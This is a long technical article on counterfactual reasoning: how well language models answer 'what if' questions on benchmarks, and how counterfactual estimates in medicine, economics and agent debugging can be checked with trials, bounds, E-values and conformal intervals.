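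A smaller change can make the choice predictable. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients already had normal blood pressure, and that B worked for 60 of those 90 and A for 30. The remaining 10 patients could raise A's total to at most 40, below B's 60, so the AI would choose B whatever its model implied about them. If A were unsafe, the AI would therefore be guaranteed not to choose it for these patients.

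Observing the AI in several settings can narrow the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if observers know only that some mechanism will change, not how. The range also widens if the AI's internal model is slightly inaccurate. If the model's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 in total, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, B could be up to 55 points worse than A instead of 40.

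Observers can infer even less from an AI's behaviour about the counterfactuals its internal model implies. One definition of fairness requires that a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to another group. If the average outcome in a group is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the internal model could imply that belonging to the other group would have changed it by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. Observers therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the AI's decisions are fair according to its own model. The share of patients harmed is somewhat easier to bound, because the limits that a trial places on it also apply to the AI's internal model.

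Richens and Everitt's theorem does not remove these limits. Their method reconstructs an agent's causal model from its choices after a wide range of changes, but an observer who had seen all those choices would already know how the agent behaves in the new settings. Bellot and colleagues' bounds also assume that the AI uses the same internal model everywhere, except for the mechanisms that have changed. Even these wide bounds could be wrong for a system like the orbit transformer, whose force predictions followed no single law.

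## How well do language models answer "what if" questions?

Language models nearly always give a fluent answer to a "what if" question. Such questions test two different abilities. If the question states all the rules, as a logic puzzle does, the model only has to compute the answer. A question about what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular also requires the model to supply the rules, using what it has learned about phones, businesses and people. Only the first kind of question usually has a known answer.

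### When the question states the rules

Models have improved quickly at the first task. CounterBench is a set of formal counterfactual questions that include the causal rules. In 2025 its creators found that language models did about as well as guessing, according to *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that six newer models answered 77% to 86% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.5.

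Many tests that use the word "counterfactual" leave out abduction, the step of inferring background factors from what happened. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, wrote questions that require it. Each question shows the model a short computer program with a visible input x and at least one hidden input. In one program, the hidden input r is a whole number from 2 to 8, and the rules are as follows:

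- If x is 15 or less, the output is r − x.
- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, the output is x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, the output is r × x.

Suppose the program received x = 10 and returned −4. What would it have returned for x = 20? The first rule applied, so r − 10 = −4 and r must be 6. With r still at 6, the third rule gives 6 × 20 = 120.

Sometimes several hidden values fit the observed output. Suppose the program reported only the last digit of its result, and it reported 0 for x = 20. Then r could be 5, 6, 7 or 8. For x = 2, the program would have reported 3, 4, 5 or 6, and a fully correct answer lists all four of these outputs.

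Vashishtha and colleagues also asked the same questions with the hidden inputs revealed, so the models did not need abduction. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were then nearly perfect on the programs. The table shows how often four models gave a fully correct answer when the inputs stayed hidden.

| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Programs with "while" loops | Three hidden inputs |
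|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 74% | 42% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69% | 78% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 4% | 42% |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models got less than half of the counterfactual questions right, but their detailed results show this only for programs with three hidden inputs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

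The models also had to do the arithmetic without running the program, so some of their mistakes were in calculation. Vashishtha and colleagues list trying every possible hidden value as a typical failure of strategy. But with only seven possible values, trying them all reliably finds the answer, and a model with access to a computer could do this instantly.

The gap also appeared in word problems. In one, six catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the food, cost $353.88 including an unstated fee per tray. The discounted food comes to $350.88, so the fee must be 50 cents a tray, and 11 trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 93% of such problems when the question stated the hidden amount (here, the fee) and 69% when it did not.

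### What training can change

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen models on short programs in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tried its own solutions and received a reward for each fully correct answer. These are the results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
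|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 14% | 59% | 68% |
| Longer programs | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Three hidden inputs | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| Programs with "while" loops | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Imitation worked well on programs like those in training, but not on programs with loops or on word problems. Reinforcement learning improved the results on every test, but the model still failed on more than 90% of programs with loops. On those, it usually followed the right plan but made mistakes in the calculations.

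### Changing a question and changing it back

Lin and colleagues propose a check called *double counterfactual consistency*, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The model answers a question, changes it, answers the new version, then undoes the change and answers again. For example, five apples at $2 each cost $10. At $3 each they would cost $15, and restoring the old price should return the answer to $10. The model passes if its first and last answers match, even if both are wrong.

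Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On a well-known set of school maths problems, most models were accurate more often than consistent. Lin and colleagues suspect the models had memorised many of the answers. On questions about short Python functions, the models were generally consistent more often than accurate.

Lin and colleagues also used the check to filter answers, having the models try again until the first and last answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This substantially improved accuracy on maths problems with an added condition. On problems with added irrelevant information, it helped the Llama and Phi models, but the Qwen models did worse with it, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning. Without those examples, the method helped the Qwen models too.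 On altered Python functions, it helped the Llama models, but the others did worse with it.

Matching answers are weak evidence of causal reasoning. A model that ignores the change will pass the check, and so will one that copies its first answer, which is still in its context when it writes the last. Lin and colleagues found signs of such copying in a model they deliberately trained for too long with matching answers as the reward. The check also involves no hidden background factors, so it tests intervention and prediction but not abduction.

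### The pull of real-world facts

A model may interpret a supposition correctly and still answer according to what is true in the real world. An early study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with altered rules. In base 9, for instance, 27 + 62 = 100, but a model that reverts to base 10 will answer 89. Lin and colleagues give another example, asking whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were a prime number. The supposition implies that it would not, even though the model's training data implies that 6 is divisible by 2.

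The effect of remembered facts is hard to measure, because a text about an invented world may be more difficult than one about the real world. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by filling the same document templates with either real or fictitious facts, so the structure and the logic of the questions stay the same. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, but part of the difference may arise because memory helps with the real versions rather than because it interferes with the fictitious ones.

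Models can also fail to find a change that would make a difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether six models could alter clinical questions just enough to change the correct answer. For example, if the best treatment is penicillin, giving the patient a penicillin allergy would change the answer. Only 228 of the 900 altered questions (25%) were valid. In 57% of the failures the correct answer stayed the same, and in 26% the model had changed too much of the case. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded about 65% of the time, so the other five averaged about 17%.

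### Open-ended questions about the world

To test questions that have no stated rules, Wang and colleagues created WhatIfBench. Its 220 questions come from websites such as Quora, a forum on alternate history and the "What If?" series by the cartoonist behind xkcd. About half concern science and technology, and most of the rest concern history and society. Each model writes a free-form explanation, and another language model, GPT-5.4, grades it in two ways:

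- **Process.** The judge breaks the explanation into separate claims and the links between them. The score is the percentage of causal links that the explanation clearly supports.
- **Coverage.** The judge applies a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the supposition, explaining the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty.

The final score is the average of the two. The table also shows how often three kinds of error occurred among answers that scored below 60.

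| Model | Final score | Drifted from the supposition | Gaps between cause and effect | Missing mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 15% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 39% | 62% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 36% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 39% | 60% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 39% | 67% | 48% |

The most common error for every model was failing to explain how a cause would lead to its effect. For example, an answer might be that cities would have kept more bookshops if smartphones had not existed, with no explanation of why. All the models got higher process scores on science and technology than on history and society.

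There are no correct answers to compare GPT-5.5's described consequences with, so its score of 64.6% is not the share of them that would really have happened. For the process score, the judge is instructed to reject a link that only common knowledge supports, so a true but unstated link earns nothing, while a false one may count if the explanation spells it out. The coverage score can penalise violations of scientific or historical constraints, but only if the judge detects them. Wang and colleagues say that the method measures coherence and support within the text and cannot establish what is true.

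The score seems to be a fairly reliable measure of coherence. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a second judge, ranked the six models in the same order, and its final scores differed by 0.6 points on average. Automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders. Answers that only restated the question scored about 6. The agreement between judges reflects how similarly people and models apply the same criteria, and is not evidence that the predicted consequences are right.

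### Reciting or knowing?

Researchers have long disagreed about what a correct causal answer shows about a language model. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues argue that language models repeat causal claims from their training text. People have often written that smoking causes cancer, and a model can learn this as a pattern of words. It can then answer a question about smoking correctly without being able to work out a causal relationship that nobody has described.

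Emre Kıcıman and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They found that models given only the names of two variables could often tell which one causes the other. Researchers need this information to draw a causal diagram and usually get it from human experts, so a model that supplies it can be useful even if its knowledge comes from books.

Both sides can be right about a well-known relationship, because a model can recite a claim that is true. The dispute matters more for questions whose answers nobody had written down when the model was trained. Researchers can test this by comparing results from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end.

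*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well models predict whether a cancer trial will run to completion or stop early. Accuracy is the probability that a model ranks a random completed trial and a random stopped trial in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. On trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.65, down from 0.84 on the main test set. Claude's fell from 0.90 to 0.72, while Gemini and DeepSeek were no longer clearly better than chance. Some of the models' earlier success probably came from memory. But a simple statistical model scored only 0.57 on the later trials, so Claude's predictions still contained useful information.

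*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no such drop when models ranked possible targets for new drugs. Across all the models, accuracy changed by only 0.007 on the same kind of scale after the cutoff. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) found that five language models given 100 examples did about as well as the best trained statistical models on six datasets released after the language models' cutoffs, so memorising the datasets can't fully explain their performance. Both papers tested prediction, though, and a model can predict well from variable names without knowing which variables cause which.

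### Predicting experiments before the results are public

Experiments that measure the effect of an intervention provide a more direct test. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well six language models could predict the size of each effect from study plans that had been publicly registered in advance. The models had no internet access, and the results became public only after each model's cutoff. The 1,459 questions came from 36 papers, nearly all of which reported randomised trials.

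Vivalt tested the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error in predicting the reported effect was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

The errors were small partly because most of the effects were small. Always predicting no effect would have given an average squared error of 0.040, about twice GPT-6 Astra's 0.021. On the same papers, Claude Fable 5 and three other recent models had errors of about 0.023, and the older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030.

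The models' stated uncertainty was also informative. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. A policymaker could therefore use the ranges to decide which programmes most need a real trial.

Some results may have leaked into the training data despite the cutoffs. Vivalt excluded papers with earlier public findings, and the models still beat the simple average after Vivalt removed the papers they had predicted best, up to half of the total. The studies may also have been unusually easy to predict, because Vivalt favoured those with detailed plans. Like the gene predictions, these forecasts concern average effects, not individual counterfactuals.

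Earlier research used GPT-4 to simulate how people would respond in survey experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's predictions with 469 effects from 70 US experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public at the model's training cutoff, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85.

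Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still be the wrong size, for example if each is exactly twice the true effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), its predictions also correlated poorly with the results of field experiments and with differences in effect between groups, such as men and women. Those differences matter for predicting how a particular person would have responded.

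Simulated answers can also look realistic without being useful for estimating treatment effects, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) indicates. Suppose that 60% of people support a policy, and that reading an argument for it raises support to 65%. A model that simulates 60% support whether or not people read the argument will be exactly right about those who didn't read it and only five points off for those who did, but it will miss the entire effect.

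### Predicting the results of AI experiments

In machine learning, researchers can run many experiments and compare each result with a model's prediction. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected records of 682 training runs of other AI models. They gave language models the settings, code and first 20% of a run, and had them predict the rest.

The most relevant test used pairs of training runs that differed by a change in the code. The change took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early results could not reflect it. From a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead in the early results was right only 46% of the time. The two models must have used knowledge about how such changes affect training. Much of that knowledge may have come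 from published research, but it was enough to predict the outcomes of new experiments.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four private AI research tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. It measured each error relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

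Unusual outcomes remained difficult to predict. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, no forecasting method reliably predicted which training runs would fail, and all the methods lost most of their skill on runs with sparse records. Adding the results of related runs to the prompt reduced the error on one common measure of training progress by 39%, so even models with broad knowledge of AI training benefited from data on similar cases.

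## How can a counterfactual answer be checked?

Researchers could score forecasts about AI training runs because both runs in each pair took place. When a patient goes untreated, however, the outcome with treatment never occurs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe the same case both with and without a treatment, or therefore the treatment's effect on that case.

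Even everyday counterfactual answers rest on assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on will say that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This assumes that the light doesn't come on by itself, which would be doubtful if it had been flickering all evening. Holland calls this approach the scientific solution. It assumes that a case stays the same from one moment to the next, so that one can try both options in turn. The statistical solution is to compare group averages instead of answering for a single case. Holland considers the assumptions behind both solutions untestable.

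Checks on a counterfactual answer are therefore indirect. They test something else that would have to be true if the answer were right.

### Comparing estimates with a randomised trial

A model that predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment also implies an average effect, which a trial can measure. The best-known comparison uses the National Supported Work programme, which offered training in the 1970s to randomly chosen Americans with very poor job prospects. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have had to do. He then checked whether the standard methods of the time could still recover the effect measured in the trial.

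*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) recounts that the trial showed training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. The estimates based on surveys did not reproduce this result. They varied widely and were often large and negative, and a method's fit to the data was little guide to its accuracy. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the two main surveys.

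Imbens and Xu applied modern methods to a later version of the data, limited to men whose 1974 earnings were recorded. They also repeated the analysis after removing men who had no close counterpart in the other group, which improves overlap.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result, all men | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Simple difference in earnings | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Modern methods | all positive, several near $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
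| Trial result, comparable men only | $1,911 | $306 |
| Modern methods, comparable men only | around $1,911 | all negative |

The modern methods seem to work with the first survey, but Imbens and Xu warn that this success may have given researchers false confidence. They ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect that must be zero. In this case, training could not have changed the men's 1975 earnings because it had not yet begun, yet every method that used survey data found a large negative "effect" on them. The test had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, so this failure does not prove the main estimates wrong, but it does remove a reason to trust them.

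A correct average can also hide errors that cancel out. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for men with different characteristics. The overall averages nearly agreed, but the separate estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial's control group and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the first survey. Models of gene activity or airline mergers that pass a test on average outcomes may have the same problem.

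A method's result can also differ from a trial's without the method being wrong. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (2020) points out that a trial and a set of medical records may cover different populations, in which the true effects differ. LaLonde's comparison avoided this problem because the trained participants were the same people in both analyses.

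### Testing simulated patients against real ones

A *digital twin* is a computer simulation of a real process, such as a patient's body, that predicts how that process will respond to different actions. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, explain that ordinary records can prove a twin wrong but cannot certify it as correct, because the patients who received a treatment may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways.

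Suppose that 70% of a group of patients received a treatment and that their heart rate afterwards averaged 90 beats a minute. The heart rates the other 30% would have had with the treatment are unknown, but suppose they must lie between 60 and 110. If everyone had received the treatment, the average would have been at least 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 and at most 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 110 = 96. A digital twin that predicts an average of 100 is therefore wrong, however the doctors chose whom to treat. A prediction between 81 and 96, such as 85, may be right or wrong.

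Cornish and colleagues extend this calculation to treatments given in several steps. Over four hours of intensive care, few patients receive exactly the same sequence of doses, so the bounds are wide. Doctors' choices are often more predictable once they have seen how a patient is responding. Grouping patients by readings taken during treatment can therefore raise the share who received a given sequence and narrow the bounds.

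They used the method to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulation of the human body, against the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. They used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities, then tested the hypotheses on the rest. Pulse failed at least one test for 10 of the 14 quantities. For example, it consistently underestimated skin temperature and blood chloride, and overestimated blood sodium and glucose. Its developers could use these results to find faults, and doctors could rely less on the outputs that failed.

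Comparing the twin directly with the patients who received the treatment can be misleading. In two groups, the simulated glucose readings looked almost equally close to the real ones, but the bounds refuted the twin in only one. In the other, unrecorded differences between patients could still have explained the gap between simulated and real readings.

Most of the hypotheses were not rejected, which is weak evidence that Pulse was right about them. The width of the bounds equals the share of patients who did not receive the treatment, multiplied by the distance between the lowest and highest possible values. If nobody received it, the bounds cover every possible value, so the check cannot reject any prediction about an untried treatment, which is where a simulation would be most useful. Cornish and colleagues also note that the results may mislead if patients' responses change after the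 test.

### Running both versions

Software comes closer to overcoming the fundamental problem because it can sometimes return to an earlier state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this to find which action caused an AI agent to fail at a task. It replays the recorded actions before the suspect one and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue.

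The procedure also replays the agent's original action in the same way, as a placebo, because the agent's later choices are partly random. Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 continuations with the new action and in 5 of 10 with the original one. Then the original failure was partly bad luck, and the new action raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Finding out how the original run would have ended with the new action would also require reusing that run's random numbers, as Chatzi and colleagues did with their replayed stories.

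In a fully deterministic simulator, the comparison can be exact. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator that saves its complete state and restores it into two branches. Researchers change one thing in the second branch, so any later difference between the branches must come from that change.

Replays can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers must measure whether a restored state matches the original instead of assuming it, and warns against correcting an agent's record of events while leaving the consequences in place. For example, if an agent deleted a file by mistake, erasing the mistake from its record but leaving the file missing would create a situation that could never have arisen. Repeating the replay does not solve such problems because, as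 *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes, averaging over more reruns cannot generally remove a systematic error.

Researchers also use simulators to test methods they hope to apply to real cases. Han and colleagues tested CAFE on artificial problems that met the conditions under which each individual's counterfactual outcome has a single answer. Success on such problems shows that a method can find the answer when its assumptions hold, but not that those assumptions hold for patients.

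One such assumption is that whatever affected the observed outcome would also have affected the alternative. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tested a planner that observes the result of one action in a simulator and uses it to choose later ones. When the same hidden disturbance lasted for the whole episode, using the observed outcome raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%, depending on the task. When a new disturbance occurred at every step, the success rate changed by −4 to +6 percentage points. The designer of a simulator chooses whether the disturbance persists, but a doctor may not know whether the cause of a patient's bad reaction would also have been present under a different treatment.

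### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

For most real decisions, researchers have no trial and can't run both versions, so a hidden cause may have influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They can't rule this out from the recorded variables, but they can calculate how strong such a cause would have to be to explain their result.

A common measure is the *E-value*, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes. If RR is the risk ratio, meaning the probability of the outcome with the treatment divided by the probability without it, then for ratios above 1

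E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden cause that is associated with both the treatment and the outcome by less than this ratio cannot fully explain the result.

*Combined use of Donepezil and Memantine increases the probability of five-year survival* gives an example from data on 12,744 people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients who took both drugs were 1.085 times as likely to survive for five years as those who had an alternative treatment. The E-value is 1.085 + √(1.085 × 0.085), or about 1.39.

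Suppose the hidden cause is good general health, which makes a patient 1.39 times as likely to survive. If all the patients on both drugs were in good health, compared with 72% of the others, the survival ratio would be 1.085 even if the drugs did nothing. If the shares were 50% and 36%, which are in the same ratio, health would produce a survival ratio of only about 1.05. A hidden cause as strong as the E-value can therefore explain the result, but only if every patient on both drugs has it.

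An even weaker hidden cause, with a ratio of 1.26 on both counts, could make the result statistically insignificant. These ratios are modest. If doctors tended to prescribe two drugs to healthier patients, the difference in survival could largely reflect that. A risk ratio of 10 would be far more secure, because its E-value would be about 19.5. In either case, judging whether a strong enough hidden cause is likely requires knowing how doctors choose treatments.

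### Ranges for a missing outcome

Instead of a single prediction, a researcher can give a range for each person's missing outcome and ask how often such ranges would be right. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, show how to do this with a guaranteed success rate. To predict what untreated patients' outcomes would have been with treatment:

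1. Divide the treated patients into two sets. Use the first to train a model that predicts a range of outcomes from a patient's characteristics.
2. Measure how far the outcomes in the second set fall outside, or inside, their predicted ranges.
3. Adjust all the ranges by the margin needed to cover the desired share of the second set, such as 90%.

Treated and untreated patients may differ in age or health, so the third step gives more weight to treated patients who resemble the untreated ones. If patients of a certain kind had a probability e of receiving the treatment, each treated patient of that kind gets a weight of (1 − e)/e, which is 4 when e is 20% and 99 when e is 1%.

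In a randomised trial, where the researchers know the treatment probabilities, the guarantee holds for any sample size and even with a poor model, although a poor model tends to produce wide ranges. Outside trials, the guarantee is approximate and requires that no hidden cause influences both treatment and outcome. The researchers must also accurately estimate either the treatment probabilities or how outcomes vary among similar patients.

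Overlap matters because the method's only data on outcomes under treatment come from treated patients. If patients of some kind could never receive the treatment, their weight is infinite and so is their range. An infinite range always contains the truth, so the guarantee still holds, but the answer is useless. The range can be infinite even with some overlap. For example, if the second set contains 200 patients with an average weight of 1, a new patient with a weight of 99 has an infinite range at 90% coverage. The problem is worse when researchers have to estimate the probabilities of treatment, because if they estimate 5% for a group whose true probability was zero, the method may return a finite range with no data to support it.

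The promised coverage is also an average over people. If one group is four times as large as another, ranges that are right for 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one are right for 90% of people overall. Lei and Candès cite an earlier result that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful ranges with the promised coverage for every kind of patient. Their method came reasonably close to this goal in simulations.

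Coverage can fail completely for people selected by their outcome, and an extreme outcome is often the reason people ask what would have happened. In the blood pressure trial, where treated readings had a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 5, a 90% range for an untreated patient's reading with the drug is 131.8 to 148.2. If the drug keeps patients in the same rank order, everyone with an untreated reading above 166.4 would have had a treated reading above 148.2. The range would then be wrong for all of these patients, though still right for 90% of patients overall.

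### The link between the two outcomes

Using the patient's own outcome could give a better range, as *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) proposes. This requires an assumption about how strongly her two potential outcomes are correlated. For the untreated patient with a reading of 158.4, and assuming that the two outcomes are jointly normal, the ranges are:

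| Assumed correlation | 90% range with the drug |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 138.4 to 148.3 |
| 0 | 131.8 to 148.2 |
| −0.8 | 131.7 to 141.6 |

*Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) argues that for blood pressure, the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment is naturally positive and often plausibly large. This is a medical judgement, since nobody has measured both outcomes in the same patient.

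Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, describes two simulators that both predict a mean outcome of 6 with treatment and 5 without, with a standard deviation of 2 in each case. The first assumes a correlation of 0.9 between a person's outcomes with and without treatment, and the second assumes −0.5. Both would pass the same comparisons with observed outcomes and with a trial's average effect, yet treatment benefits 87% of people in the first and 61% in the second. If the two outcomes need not follow a joint normal distribution, the share who benefit could be as low as about 20%.

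Earlier measurements can sometimes refute an assumed link. Suppose the blood pressure trial had also recorded each patient's reading beforehand, and patients who started high tended to end high in both groups. Then the drug could not have reversed the ranking of the whole population, because a reversal would have made treated patients who started high tend to end low.

In *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) turn this idea into a general test. They applied it to an HIV trial that compared one drug with a combination of two, using counts of two types of immune cell before treatment and 20 weeks later. Three rules for matching patients' outcomes across the two treatments passed. Two preserved ranks but took the cell types in different orders, and the third used optimal transport. A rule that flipped one of the underlying factors failed decisively. The test could therefore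 detect a badly wrong rule but could not distinguish between similar ones, whose predictions typically differed by about 0.15 standard deviations.

The test also requires that the earlier measurements affect the outcome only through the patient's underlying state, and that each state correspond to exactly one outcome under each treatment. Otherwise, the drug could still reverse the order among patients who started with the same reading. For patients who are alike in everything recorded, no observation shows which outcome with the drug goes with which outcome without it.

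## What can counterfactual estimates support when choosing a treatment?

Choosing a treatment means comparing what would happen to a patient under each option. Many medical models instead predict what will happen to a patient under the care doctors already give. Using these predictions to choose a treatment can be dangerous.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for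 Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. But a hospital that used the model's rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home some of the patients who most needed intensive care.

Higher accuracy would not have solved the problem. Suppose that 8% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care and 30% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 8% for patients with asthma is exactly right and will pass every test on new patients from the same hospitals. But to decide whether to admit a patient with asthma, the doctor also needs to know the 30% risk of death at home. If doctors never sent a patient with asthma home, there is no overlap and the records cannot supply that figure.

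Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they assigned the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The team still chose logistic regression because people could see what it had learned about asthma and correct it. A neural network might have contained similar errors that nobody would find, for example about pregnant women if they too received more aggressive treatment.

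Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 patients to build a more accurate model that people can still read. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can change the asthma score by hand, but the correct value has to come from medical knowledge.

### Does the doctor need to know who would be harmed?

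A doctor who knows the probability of survival under each option avoids the asthma mistake. Researchers disagree about whether she also needs to know how likely the treatment is to save or kill the patient, which depends on both potential outcomes. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that she does. In their invented example, a randomised trial of a drug for a deadly disease finds that 49% of treated patients survive, compared with 21% of untreated ones. The figures for men and women are almost identical. A survey then records what happens when people choose for themselves. These are its results per 1,000 people of each sex:

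| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug and survived | 490 | 189 |
| Chose the drug and died | 210 | 511 |
| Avoided the drug and survived | 210 | 210 |
| Avoided the drug and died | 90 | 90 |

According to the trial, 490 of the 1,000 men would survive if they all took the drug. In the survey, 490 men took it and survived, so none of the 300 men who avoided it would have survived with it. But 210 of those 300 survived without it, so the drug would have killed those 210. The trial also implies that 210 men would survive if nobody took the drug. These are the 210 who avoided it and survived, so the 490 who took it and survived would have died without it.

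Based on the trial, 489 of the women would survive if all of them took the drug. Only 189 of the women who chose it survived, so the other 300 survivors would have to be the 300 women who avoided it. The drug would therefore harm none of the women who avoided it. It also harmed none of the women who chose it, because none of them would have survived without it.

| Type of patient | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
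| Survives only with the drug | 490 | 279 |
| Survives only without the drug | 210 | 0 |
| Survives either way | 0 | 210 |
| Dies either way | 300 | 511 |

These numbers are exact because the upper and lower bounds that Tian and Pearl derived are equal in this case. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, whereas a man has to weigh a 49% chance that it will save him against a 21% chance that it will kill him.

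Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reply that the counterfactual approach is "dangerously misguided". They argue that the trial results are enough to choose a treatment for a new male patient about whom the doctor knows nothing else. His chance of survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, so they conclude that he should take it. Suppose instead that doctors try to "do no harm" by giving each death the drug causes three times the weight of each life it saves. Per 1,000 men, the 210 deaths caused then count as 630, which exceeds the 490 lives saved, so the doctors withhold the drug. Under that policy 210 of the 1,000 men survive, compared with 490 if all of them take the drug.

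### How much weight does harm deserve?

The share of patients saved minus the share killed always equals the average effect, which for men is 49% − 21% = 28%. Anyone who gives the two equal weight will therefore make the same choice with or without counterfactuals. In this example, the choice changes only if a death the drug causes counts more than 2⅓ times as much as a life it saves. Whether it should count that much is a moral question, which we cannot settle with data.

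Mueller and Pearl also consider a trial of a drug that relieves pain, in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl expect the second possibility to scare away people who don't urgently need the pain relief. But under both possibilities, a patient who cannot tell which group she belongs to has a 10% risk of death with or without the drug. She has a reason to refuse it only if she thinks it worse to die from a drug she chose than from a disease she left untreated. If she cares only about her chance of survival and her pain, Dawid and Senn are right that the drug's average effects are enough to make the choice.

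The choice between averages and counterfactuals also affects two common calculations:

- **Scarce doses.** Dawid and Senn would give them to the patients with the largest average effect. Men and women are practically tied on this measure, but someone who gives extra weight to harm would treat the women first.
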